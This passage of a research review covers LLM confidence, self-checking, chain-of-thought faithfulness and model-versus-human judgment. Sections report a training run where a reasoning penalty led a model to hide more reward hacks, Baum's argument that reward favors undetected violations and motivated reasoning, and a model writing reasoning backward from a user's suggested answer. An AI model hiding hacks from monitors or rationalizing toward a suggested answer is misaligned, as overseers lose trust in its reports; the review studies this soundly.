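The activation at the line break might still represent the answer rather than the model's confidence in it. To find out which, the researchers copied this activation from one question to another. Copying it from a low-confidence trial lowered the confidence rating of a high-confidence answer, and copying it in the other direction raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. Both changes were larger than those from swapping activations between two trials with equal confidence.

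Finally, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt.

| Blocked path | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Line break to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |
| Colon to line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Colon to question and answer | about 10%, same as control | – |

The model therefore seems to collect information about its confidence from the answer, store it at the line break and retrieve it when it gives a rating. But with the longer prompt, much of this information must normally travel another way. Blocking all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings, and 40% still changed when only the path through the line break was left open.

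It is also less clear that the model evaluates its answer automatically. The prompt opens by telling the model that it will see an answer it gave earlier, which may lead it to assess the answer before it reaches the request. Removing that opening sentence would better test whether the evaluation is automatic.

To find out whether the ratings merely reflect token probabilities, the researchers compared how well different regressions predict them:

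R²_unique = R²_both − R²_probabilities.

Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the average and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. The activations at the line break explained another 38%. For comparison, the model's ratings of the same questions in a separate run explained 40%.

This is good evidence that Gemma's ratings reflect more than token probabilities. However, the 38% measures what a probe can decode at layer 40, well past the layers where steering at the line break worked best. It doesn't measure how much information the model retrieved.

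The main results also held in Qwen2.5-7B. In Magistral, a model that reasons before answering, patching and swapping worked, but ablating the line break had no effect, probably because the written reasoning carried the same information.

A second-order evaluation can still be biased. People often become more confident in an option because they chose it, a tendency psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Earlier experiments found a similar bias in language models.

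### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A model could also rate its answers by how hard the question seems, without assessing its own abilities. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard. They differed mainly in their criterion, or how readily they said yes.

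The researchers then looked at questions that one model predicted it could answer and another predicted it could not. If these predictions reflected each model's own abilities, the first model should do better on these questions. This advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences in overall accuracy. Claude's predictions matched Gemini's performance about as well as Claude's own. Reasoning models seemed to predict their performance better on mathematics, but they did so by trying to solve the problem while deciding whether they could.

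This is consistent with the Gemma results, because a prediction made before answering can't draw on an evaluation of the answer. It shows that a confidence signal can be useful without being self-knowledge. Researchers could run the same comparison on ratings given after answering, by checking whether a model's ratings predict its own errors better than they predict another model's errors.

Like models, people infer what they know from cues, as the psychologist Asher Koriat argued in the 1990s. But the models' predictions reflect surprisingly little of what each model can do.

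### Ratings stuck near the maximum

Many small models barely vary their stated confidence. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) asked seven of them 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, they stated 95 or more in 91.7% of trials, though most answered only 59–76% of the questions correctly. Two models never stated a confidence below 50.

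A model's internal signals often contain information about whether its answer is right that its stated confidence lacks. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how well different signals in Gemma-3-4B separate right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.55, close to chance. The spread of probabilities over the first answer token reached 0.70, and probes on the activations ranged from 0.62 to 0.84.

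Model size doesn't fully explain why the ratings in the tracing experiments were more informative. Qwen2.5-7B was one of the seven models with saturated ratings, yet it gave graded ratings when a second prompt showed the model its answer and offered named categories. Asking a model to assess a finished answer may work better than asking it to add a number as it answers, although the two studies differ in several ways.

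The saturated ratings also weaken one argument for second-order confidence. Token probabilities predict these ratings poorly too, but only because the ratings hardly vary. Being unrelated to token probabilities is therefore not enough to show second-order confidence, and the ratings must also track something else. On a hard multiple-choice benchmark, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points above accuracy and 25–60 points above the confidence implied by token probabilities.

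Training can connect a model's stated confidence to its internal signal. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each question from Gemma-3-4B and trained the model to state a confidence that matched the share that were right. The planned version kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high, and stated confidence got slightly worse. An exploratory version that used all the questions raised the AUC to 0.77. But the model then almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57% to 50%.

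### Deciding whether to answer

A model's confidence matters more if it affects what the model does. In some experiments, an animal can take or decline a test, and its choice reveals how confident it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to four language models, using 1,000 four-option trivia questions.

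In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, after rescaling it to match accuracy on other questions. In the second phase, the models could also abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

Confidence from the first phase predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or any other factor tested. A 10-percentage-point rise in confidence made GPT-4o about 12 points less likely to abstain. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. But confidence explained only a modest part of the variation in whether it abstained (a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 0 means it explains nothing).

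In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma-3-27B toward low or high confidence to test whether confidence affects abstention. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered toward low confidence, and 7.0% when steered toward high confidence. The researchers attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice.

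This division is close to circular. Gemma picks its most probable option, so it abstains exactly when abstaining has the highest probability, and the supposed shift in confidence includes that same probability. The steering direction also comes from trials that differed in how far the best answer beat abstaining, so a direction that only encodes "choose option 5" could produce the same results. A direction taken from the first phase, when the models couldn't abstain, would give a stronger test.

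In the fourth phase, the prompt told models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold T. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at

T₅₀ = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6.

When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. If it had followed the instruction exactly, it would have switched from answering to abstaining at 80%. GPT-4o therefore combined the instruction with its own confidence but was far too cautious. This phase avoids the circularity because the confidence values come from the first phase, but the researchers varied only the threshold, not the confidence.

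Stated confidence also helped predict whether a model would abstain, in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for answer probabilities. This was true even though stated confidence was worse than answer probabilities at identifying correct answers. The choice to abstain thus seems to draw on something reflected in stated confidence but not in answer probabilities, as a second-order account would predict.

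### Rejecting an answer after giving it

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether a model can recognize its own mistakes. They had Gemma-3-27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so it can tell the two apart to some extent but accepts answers very leniently. It accepted a smaller share of the wrong answers that the researchers supplied, especially implausible ones.

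Token probabilities did not predict which of its wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUC 0.48). If its confidence were first-order, it should have mainly rejected those to which it had given a low probability. The confidence it had stated earlier did predict the rejections (0.74), and a probe at the line break after the answer predicted them almost perfectly (0.96). This is the best evidence here for second-order confidence, although the probe predicts whether Gemma will reject an answer, not whether the answer is right.

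Patching showed that the information at the line break can influence the verdict. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced d′, a measure of sensitivity on which 0 is chance, from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89. Ablating the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. In some layers, ablating both did more damage than ablating the answer token alone.

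Kumaran and colleagues compare how a model produces an answer to human recall, and how it checks the answer to recognition, which draws on partly different processes. Someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may still recognize that "Sydney" is wrong. The analogy explains how a model could reject an answer that it had ranked first.

Gemma is better at recognizing its errors than at fixing them. When asked for a second answer, it changed 97% of the wrong answers it had judged incorrect and 27% of the wrong answers it had judged correct. In both groups, only about a third of the new answers were right. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

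The researchers conclude that Gemma encodes whether it has the knowledge to correct an error. The evidence is weak for Gemma's own errors, because the probe predicted successful corrections with an AUC of only 0.61. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.86 for wrong answers that the researchers supplied. But Gemma would have answered many of those questions correctly on its own, so the probe may mostly have detected which questions Gemma could answer.

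### Computing a sum without checking it

A model can have the information it needs to spot an error and still fail to use it when checking an answer. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models worked solutions to check, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." All four could compute the sum correctly every time. Yet Qwen2.5-1.5B judged only about 12% of these cases correctly, because it usually accepted a solution if the same wrong number appeared in both the equation and the final sentence.

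The models mostly checked whether the numbers matched. Some attention heads in the lower and middle layers respond when the digits of the two results agree. Replacing the activations of six of these heads with activations from a solution whose numbers disagreed made Qwen2.5-1.5B much better at detecting the error, while doing the same to six random heads did not.

The model checked the digits in its middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum only in higher ones. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the sum wasn't available for the check. When the researchers added activations from layer 22 to those in layer 1, accuracy on the matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

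A person who checks a restaurant bill by comparing the total with the card receipt makes the same kind of mistake, but a person can decide to add up the items again. A model that must answer immediately can't return to an earlier layer, but one that writes out its reasoning can redo the sum in the text and compare the results. The experiment covers only very small models and single-digit sums, so it explains one way checking can fail but doesn't show how well current models check arithmetic.

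### Checking answers during reasoning

Reasoning models often produce an answer, re-check it and try again before they finish. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict whether these intermediate answers were correct in six models, including QwQ-32B and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The probes' AUC ranged from about 0.67 on some logic puzzles to over 0.9 on competition mathematics.

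The probes may partly detect how hard a problem is. In one model, they predicted correctness with 65% accuracy a tenth of the way through a stretch of reasoning, well before the answer appeared, compared with a peak of 79%. The probes also transferred poorly from mathematics to logic, and one trained on school mathematics reached only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. A better test would compare right and wrong intermediate answers to the same problem, which would hold difficulty constant.

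Zhang and colleagues reduced token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy by stopping the reasoning once a probe's confidence in an answer was high enough. They conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but don't use this information efficiently. People look for more information when their confidence is low, so a well-calibrated person should stop looking sooner when an answer is probably right. But the probe, like the probes on LLM judges, may have combined information that the model itself had never combined into a judgment.

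Ablation gives more direct evidence that a model uses an internal check. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads stopped the model from verifying its solutions. They found similar components in the base model and in a general DeepSeek-R1 model, which suggests that reasoning training builds partly on components the base model already has. Checking is unusually easy in CountDown, though, because the prompt contains the target number and the model only has to compare its result with it.

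## Written reasoning and the reasons models give

When a reasoning model writes "let me check that", it may or may not perform a check that affects its answer. A chain of thought can have three roles. The model can use the text to work out its verdict. The text can describe a computation that takes place in the activations and would have led to the same verdict without the text. Or it can justify a verdict that the model reached on other grounds. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict.

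### Telling the roles apart

Suppose an LLM judge writes that an essay contains two factual errors and then rates it 2 out of 5. A researcher can replace "two factual errors" with "no factual errors" and let the model finish. If c is the original reasoning, c′ the edited version and x the essay, then

effect of the edit = P(2 | x, c) − P(2 | x, c′).

If the probability of a 2 falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the rating depends heavily on the written reasoning. If it stays at 0.9, the model is probably basing the rating on the essay itself. A small effect can also mean that the model detected the false sentence and ignored it, as a good judge should.

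Researchers can also cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately. If the model rates an essay 2 after its first sentence of reasoning and after every later sentence, the later sentences did not change the rating, though they may still describe the essay's faults accurately.

A third method is to check for a verdict before the reasoning starts, either with a probe or by having the model answer without reasoning. An early leaning doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect, because the model may still revise it. For example, writing out the steps changed many verdicts in the belief-bias experiments by Bertolazzi and colleagues, but it hardly changed GPT-4.1's penalty for unfavorable surface cues. The effect of written reasoning therefore seems to vary with the task.

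To test whether the text leaves something out, which none of these methods shows, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a user's suggested answer. When the hint changes the verdict, they check whether the model mentions it. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) cites work from 2023 in which a chain of thought often rationalized an answer after the fact. If the model doesn't mention a hint that changed its verdict, its stated reasons are incomplete, but some of them may still have contributed to it.

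### Working backward from a suggested answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a hint affected the reasoning of their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one prompt, the user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model, which can't compute that cosine directly, divided 4 by 5 internally, wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and then multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get 4.

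The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the internal features for "4" and for division by 5, which moved the model away from writing 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new answer. On a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the same model computed the root, and a wrong suggestion did not change the result.

Editing the written reasoning would probably not have revealed the problem with the cosine. If a researcher had replaced 0.8 with 0.6, the model would presumably have multiplied by 5 and answered 3, since the final answer depends on the written cosine. That result would not show that the model had chosen 0.8 to reach the suggested answer. An edit tests P(v | x, c), how the verdict depends on the reasoning, while the hint affected P(c | x), which reasoning the model writes.

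These are hand-picked examples from one model, and the tracing method captures only part of the computation. The method also didn't show why the model used the hint at all.

### Adding 36 and 59

The same researchers found a simpler mismatch between mechanism and explanation when they had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. The model uses two pathways at once. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses only the last digits to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

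When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same two pathways as before.

An intervention supports the claim that the last-digit pathway affects the model's output. The features for adding a 6 and a 9 are also active in other texts, including a citation where the model has to predict the year a journal's volume 36 appeared. Replacing them with the features for adding a 9 and a 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

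The model's explanation is a good justification because it shows why 95 is correct. It is also partly right as a report of the model's computation, since the model does combine 6 and 9, but the researchers didn't find the carrying it describes. The question "How did you get that?" is ambiguous, since a teacher who asks it often wants a method that works. A better test would make clear that the question is about the model's own computation and ask it to choose between the school method and a description of the two pathways.

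The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training on sums shaped the pathways it uses to add, while its explanation imitates explanations that people wrote. Ordinary training does not require the explanation to match those pathways.

Other models also seem to add differently from the method taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that combines a number's size with its position in repeating cycles. They propose that the models add by combining the positions of the two numbers, much like moving a clock hand forward. Baeumel's *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that models look only one digit ahead when they add, and make errors when a carry starts further ahead.

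Such errors show why a false explanation matters even when the answer is right. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit is 4 only because 7 + 5 produces a carry, which turns the 9 in the tens column into 10 and produces a second carry. The one-digit limit makes this sum difficult for a model, but someone who believed that the model used the school method would expect it to get the sum right.

### When training penalizes what a model writes

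Developers can accidentally make written reasoning less informative. Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without properly doing the task, was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

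If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The large drop in the use of hacking terms therefore overstates how much less the model disclosed, perhaps because it still mentioned many hacks in fewer or milder words.

In a comparable run, after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The drop was therefore probably caused by the penalty, and not just by the model having less to write about shortcuts once they became routine. The penalized run was not part of any production model, and a single run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

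For someone who reads the reasoning, the main consequence is that finding no mention of hacking becomes weaker evidence that a solution is honest. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are hacks and the reasoning for honest solutions never mentions hacking. If 11.2% of hacks go unmentioned, a solution whose reasoning doesn't mention hacking has a 2.7% chance of being a hack. If 36.4% go unmentioned, the chance is 8.3%. An admission of hacking remains good evidence in both cases. OpenAI found that GPT-4o detected hacking in coding tasks much better when it could read a reasoning model's chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

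Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep it honest. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes an agent that earns rewards for completing a task and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In the simplest case, breaking the rule pays if

g > q × L,

where g is the extra reward, q the chance of detection and L the penalty. With an extra reward of 2, a penalty of 10 and a 10% chance of detection, the agent gains 2 and loses 1 on average. Baum argues that for similar reasons, training can favor motivated reasoning even when the reward doesn't directly evaluate the reasoning. One way this could happen is that an argument for ignoring the rule leads to the profitable violation, so training reinforces both.

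Baum's argument rests on an analysis of incentives, not an experiment. It could also apply to LLM judges. If the human labels used to train a judge favor long answers, training rewards any reasoning that concludes the longer answer is better. The judge could learn to praise that answer's depth or clarity without mentioning its length.

### Moral reasons in the text

Moral verdicts are harder to check, because different arguments can support the same verdict. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B judge 1,200 scenarios in four written steps. For each step, another model then divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including Kantian duty, utilitarianism (which judges acts by their effect on total welfare) and virtue ethics.

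The leading theory changed in 55.4–57.7% of transitions between consecutive steps, and only 16.4–17.8% of the chains kept the same one throughout. This measure exaggerates how freely the models switched between theories. An even split would give each theory 20 points, and the most prominent theory at each step averaged only 24 to 29, so small differences in scoring can change which theory leads. All three models also moved toward utilitarianism at the third step, where the prompt included an instruction to consider multiple perspectives.

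It is also unclear whether the changes are flaws. The scoring model gave the chains an average of about 0.19 out of 1 for how well they justified their changes of theory. Chains without any change automatically scored 1 and account for nearly all of that average, so the remaining chains must have averaged about 0.02. Yet human annotators called the changes logically justified in 94.4% of 90 judgments. Because the scoring model and the annotators disagree so much, the low score is weak evidence about the models' reasoning.

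Another experiment tested whether the form of the reasoning affects the verdict. Verdicts from six OpenAI models matched the benchmark labels 60.8% of the time when the models reasoned in set steps and could use any moral theory, compared with 53.8% when they answered freely. Restricting the stepwise reasoning to one theory lowered agreement to 53.4%. The written steps seem to affect the verdicts, but the restriction also changed the task, because a model told to reason as a Kantian may correctly give the Kantian verdict and still disagree with the label.

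Huang and colleagues also trained probes to predict the mix of theories at each step. In the two models with downloadable weights, the probes had 16.8–22.2% less error than a baseline that used only the step number. The theory a model invokes can therefore be partly decoded from its activations, but this doesn't show that the theory determines the verdict. To test that, researchers could replace a Kantian step with a utilitarian one that supports the same action, and then with one that opposes it. If only the opposing step changed the verdict, the model would be responding to which side the argument favors rather than to its theory.

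### Reporting decision weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Interpretability* that models can sometimes report how they reach decisions, unlike in the addition example. They invented 100 characters who each make one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, is shopping for a condo. As in the lens model, each character scores an option with a weighted sum, using five attributes such as ceiling height. The weights are random numbers from −100 to 100. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing the models the weights.

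They then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights that the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models couldn't infer the weights from choices visible in the conversation, and they couldn't guess them from common sense, because a character such as Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The table shows the correlations between reported and actual weights.

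| Weights and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned weights, reported by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native weights for new characters | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first three rows are strong evidence that the fine-tuned models have information about their own weights that the original models lack. The rows somewhat understate how accurate that information is, because weights estimated from 50 choices contain noise. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models find the weights by introspection. Fine-tuning on the choices might also have taught the models to describe Macbeth as someone who likes low ceilings.

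The results for native weights, which the models had without fine-tuning on a character's choices, are weaker evidence of self-knowledge because a model can use common sense both to choose and to report. If it expects most people to want a large condo, it will choose large condos and also report a high weight for size. The comparison that Moran and Whiting used for predictions of success would help test for self-knowledge. If a model has it, the model's reports should match its own weights better than they match another model's.

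A model's ability to report the factors behind a choice accurately when asked doesn't guarantee that its written reasoning is faithful. Plunkett and colleagues point out that they tested this ability, while studies of chain of thought usually test whether models mention the factors unprompted. A judge might correctly state how much weight it gives to length when asked and still never mention length in its explanations.

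### Rating an internal state

Some self-reports also respond to internal states, but they can be poor measures of them. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters hold 100 conversations each. After every turn, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared these ratings with readings from probes for the same four states. They kept the questions and ratings out of the conversation so that earlier ratings couldn't influence later ones.

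Steering along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the researchers could infer little from the ratings about the model's state before the question. Even in the 13 combinations with a clear positive association, the probe's reading of the preceding response explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings. Its reading at the start of the answer explained 13.6% in 19 combinations. Over the ten turns, the average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell.

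Asking the model about its feelings seems to disturb what the question is meant to measure. The question shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the last response shifted them just as much, so the disturbance isn't specific to questions about feelings. The closer match after the question may arise partly because the probe then also picks up the rating the model is about to give.

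The ratings also weren't specific to the state being rated. A rating was most closely associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the happiness rating followed the probe for interest (0.77) far more than the probe for happiness (0.10). The models' self-ratings also rose and fell with their ratings of the user. In larger models, these two sets of ratings were somewhat more distinct, and the question shifted the probe scores slightly less. But the self-ratings didn't become more specific to the state being rated, and they didn't track the state before the question any better.

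Confidence ratings looked better in the experiments on Gemma, where information about an answer's reliability was present before the model was asked for a rating. These ratings concern an answer the model has just given, whereas a rating of happiness may not correspond to anything the model keeps track of. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether models can introspect in general, and each kind of report needs to be checked separately against an internal or behavioral measure.

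### How people explain their judgments

People also misreport the reasons for their judgments. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. The shoppers explained their choice by the quality of the stockings and didn't mention position. An LLM judge does much the same when it picks whichever answer is shown second, even after the two are swapped, and gives clarity as the reason.

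In later experiments on choice blindness, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch, and some gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected.

But people are sometimes right about their reasons. Plunkett and colleagues cite research in which people's reported decision weights correlated at about 0.80 with their actual ones, the highest correlation yet found. The trained models came close, at 0.74 and 0.75. The untrained models, at 0.54 and 0.50, are a fairer comparison with people who have had no such training.

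The parallel with the shoppers works best for explanations that come after a verdict, such as the account of carrying the one. The shoppers' explanations couldn't have influenced choices they had already made. But a chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the model's input, so even a bad reason in it can change the verdict. Written reasoning is therefore more informative than an explanation given afterward, but also more dangerous when it is wrong.

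Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their choices using shared beliefs about why people do things. Those beliefs are at least about people, and someone who says they added two numbers by carrying the one has usually learned to add that way. A language model also takes its explanations from human writing, but its own computation may be quite different from a person's. Its false explanations will therefore tend to describe how a person would have reached the judgment, which makes them hard for human readers to spot.

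## How model verdicts compare with human ones

A language model can give the same verdicts as people without using the same cues. Imagine that Ana and Ben each sort news sites into a better and a worse half. Ana looks only at how well a site sources its claims, and Ben looks only at its reputation. If the two cues follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, Ana and Ben agree on a share of the sites equal to

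agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

When the correlation between sites' reputation and their sourcing is 0.9, model and human verdicts agree on 86% of sites, although they are based on different cues. On newly founded sites, whose reputation doesn't yet reflect their sourcing, the correlation is 0 and the verdicts agree half the time, as expected by chance.

When the cues in the test cases are correlated, high agreement between models and humans is weak evidence that they use the same method. To find out which cue a judge uses, researchers need cases in which the cues support different verdicts, or enough varied cases to estimate how much weight the judge gives each cue.

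### Rating the credibility of news sites

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, by Loru and colleagues, first compared six models' judgments of news credibility with those of experts. The models, which included DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, read the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites and labeled each site reliable or unreliable, without receiving a definition of either word. The researchers compared these labels with those of NewsGuard, an organization whose raters apply fixed criteria such as transparency and factual accuracy.

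The models recognized 85–97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on the reliable sites. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these, and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. These two models may mainly be applying a stricter criterion than the others.

Among the sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers sampled equal numbers of sites from each political group, so the mix of sites doesn't explain the difference. They attribute it to the training text, in which extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together.

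A judge can show this pattern without any political preference. Suppose 70% of left-leaning sites and 30% of right-leaning sites are reliable, and a certain style of homepage is twice as common among reliable sites as among unreliable ones. By Bayes' rule, a site with this style has an 82% chance of being reliable if it leans left and a 46% chance if it leans right. A judge who relies on these probabilities accepts the first and rejects the second. This may reduce the judge's errors overall, but it penalizes a careful right-leaning site because other right-leaning sites are often unreliable.

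The comparison with ordinary people was much smaller and involved only one model. Fifty participants and a set of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 27 Italian sites using the same procedure. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, read a site's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict.

The agents flagged every site that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but they also rejected many reliable sites, and rejecting every site would have caught all the unreliable ones too. The participants called unreliable sites reliable about as often as they did reliable ones. The agents rejected 77% of the sites that the participants had accepted.

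Participants and agents both ranked factual accuracy first. The agents usually put ownership transparency among their top three criteria too, but the participants rarely chose it and often placed it last. The participants ranked manipulative language and professional writing higher.

### What criteria and keywords reveal about a method

Loru and colleagues think that the models rely on word associations and statistical patterns, whereas people reason about content. Their evidence comes from the stated criteria, the words in the models' explanations, and a test in which the models saw only a site's web address.

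The criteria do little to support this contrast. The paper interprets the high rank of factual accuracy as a likely sign of deliberation in people and of learned associations in models. Both groups gave it the same rank, so the difference in interpretation has to come from prior assumptions about people and models.

The agents also chose and ranked their criteria before reading any of a site's content, so they may not have followed that ranking when reaching their verdicts. Separate agents rated each site from 1 to 5 on every chosen criterion. As in the lens model, a regression of the final verdicts on those ratings would estimate more directly how much each criterion counted, but it would need many more than 27 sites.

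The models' keywords are also hard to interpret. The models used words such as "misinformation" and "conspiracy" for unreliable sites, and words related to transparency and neutrality for reliable ones. An expert who had checked every claim on a site would probably choose similar words. The researchers also found that a few keywords account for most uses, but they note that the same is true of words in ordinary language.

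The models often cited the words "trump", "biden" and "deep state" from the homepages as reasons for calling a site unreliable. If they relied on such words, replacing the politicians' names with neutral descriptions should change some verdicts. Without such an experiment, the keywords are only the models' own explanations, which can be wrong about how they reached their verdicts.

The test with web addresses provides the best evidence. Agreement with NewsGuard was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of relevant sites a judge finds with the share of its selections that are correct. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the address, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. Giving every site the same label would score between 0.65 and 0.68, so both models must already have contained some information about many of the sites.

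This shows that the models could use reputation, but not that they ignored the homepage when they were given one. Researchers could separate the two cues by putting a reliable site's text under an unreliable site's address, and the reverse. A model that judges by reputation should give the rating that fits the address. People should take the same test. Relying on reputation wouldn't always be a fault, since professional fact-checkers often leave an unfamiliar site to see what other sources say about it.

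### Deciding whom to trust

Experiments on trust come closer to estimating how much weight a judge gives each trait. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) used descriptions of people that varied separately in competence, benevolence and integrity, as well as in age, gender and religion. The judges rated a manager, or decided how much to lend or donate, how long to travel with a guide, or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The researchers ran 43,200 simulations with five models and surveyed 1,000 people.

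The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with trust.

| Decision | Competence: GPT-5 | People | Benevolence: GPT-5 | People | Integrity: GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a manager | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Lending money | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Donating money | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.21 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Traveling with a guide | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
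| Hiring a babysitter | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Lerman and Dover conclude that models and people trust for similar reasons but that models are more extreme and consistent. The models separated good from bad managers more sharply than people did. Describing a manager's competence as high rather than low raised the models' ratings by 3.58 points on average, compared with 1.57 for people. But the correlations for managers and guides are about as high for people as for GPT-5, so the conclusion that models are more consistent applies mainly to the other three decisions.

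The low human figures for loans and donations also don't show that people judged erratically. Suppose one donor gives $10 to a weak applicant and $20 to a strong one, while a richer donor gives $1,000 and $2,000. Both double the amount for the stronger applicant, yet the correlation between applicant strength and donation size is only 0.31. Repeated runs of one model don't differ in wealth this way. Lerman and Dover acknowledge this mismatch. Removing it would require asking each person about many applicants and fitting a separate formula to each person's answers.

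People's ratings of the three traits were also highly correlated, which psychologists call a halo effect. Someone who seemed competent also seemed kind and honest. The models kept the traits more separate. This made their readings of the descriptions more accurate, because the researchers had varied the traits independently and a person's competence did not predict their honesty. Outside the experiment, good qualities may often go together, so inferring one from another can be reasonable.

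The models did worse on age, gender and religion. Most of them recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. Jewish applicants received about $2,000 to $14,000 more, depending on the model. These effects were small or absent for babysitters and most guides. People showed weaker and less regular biases, but bias was easier to detect in the models because each made about 1,700 decisions per scenario, compared with about 200 people, and people may hide a prejudice in a survey. Even so, a lender that used these models would treat similar applicants very differently.

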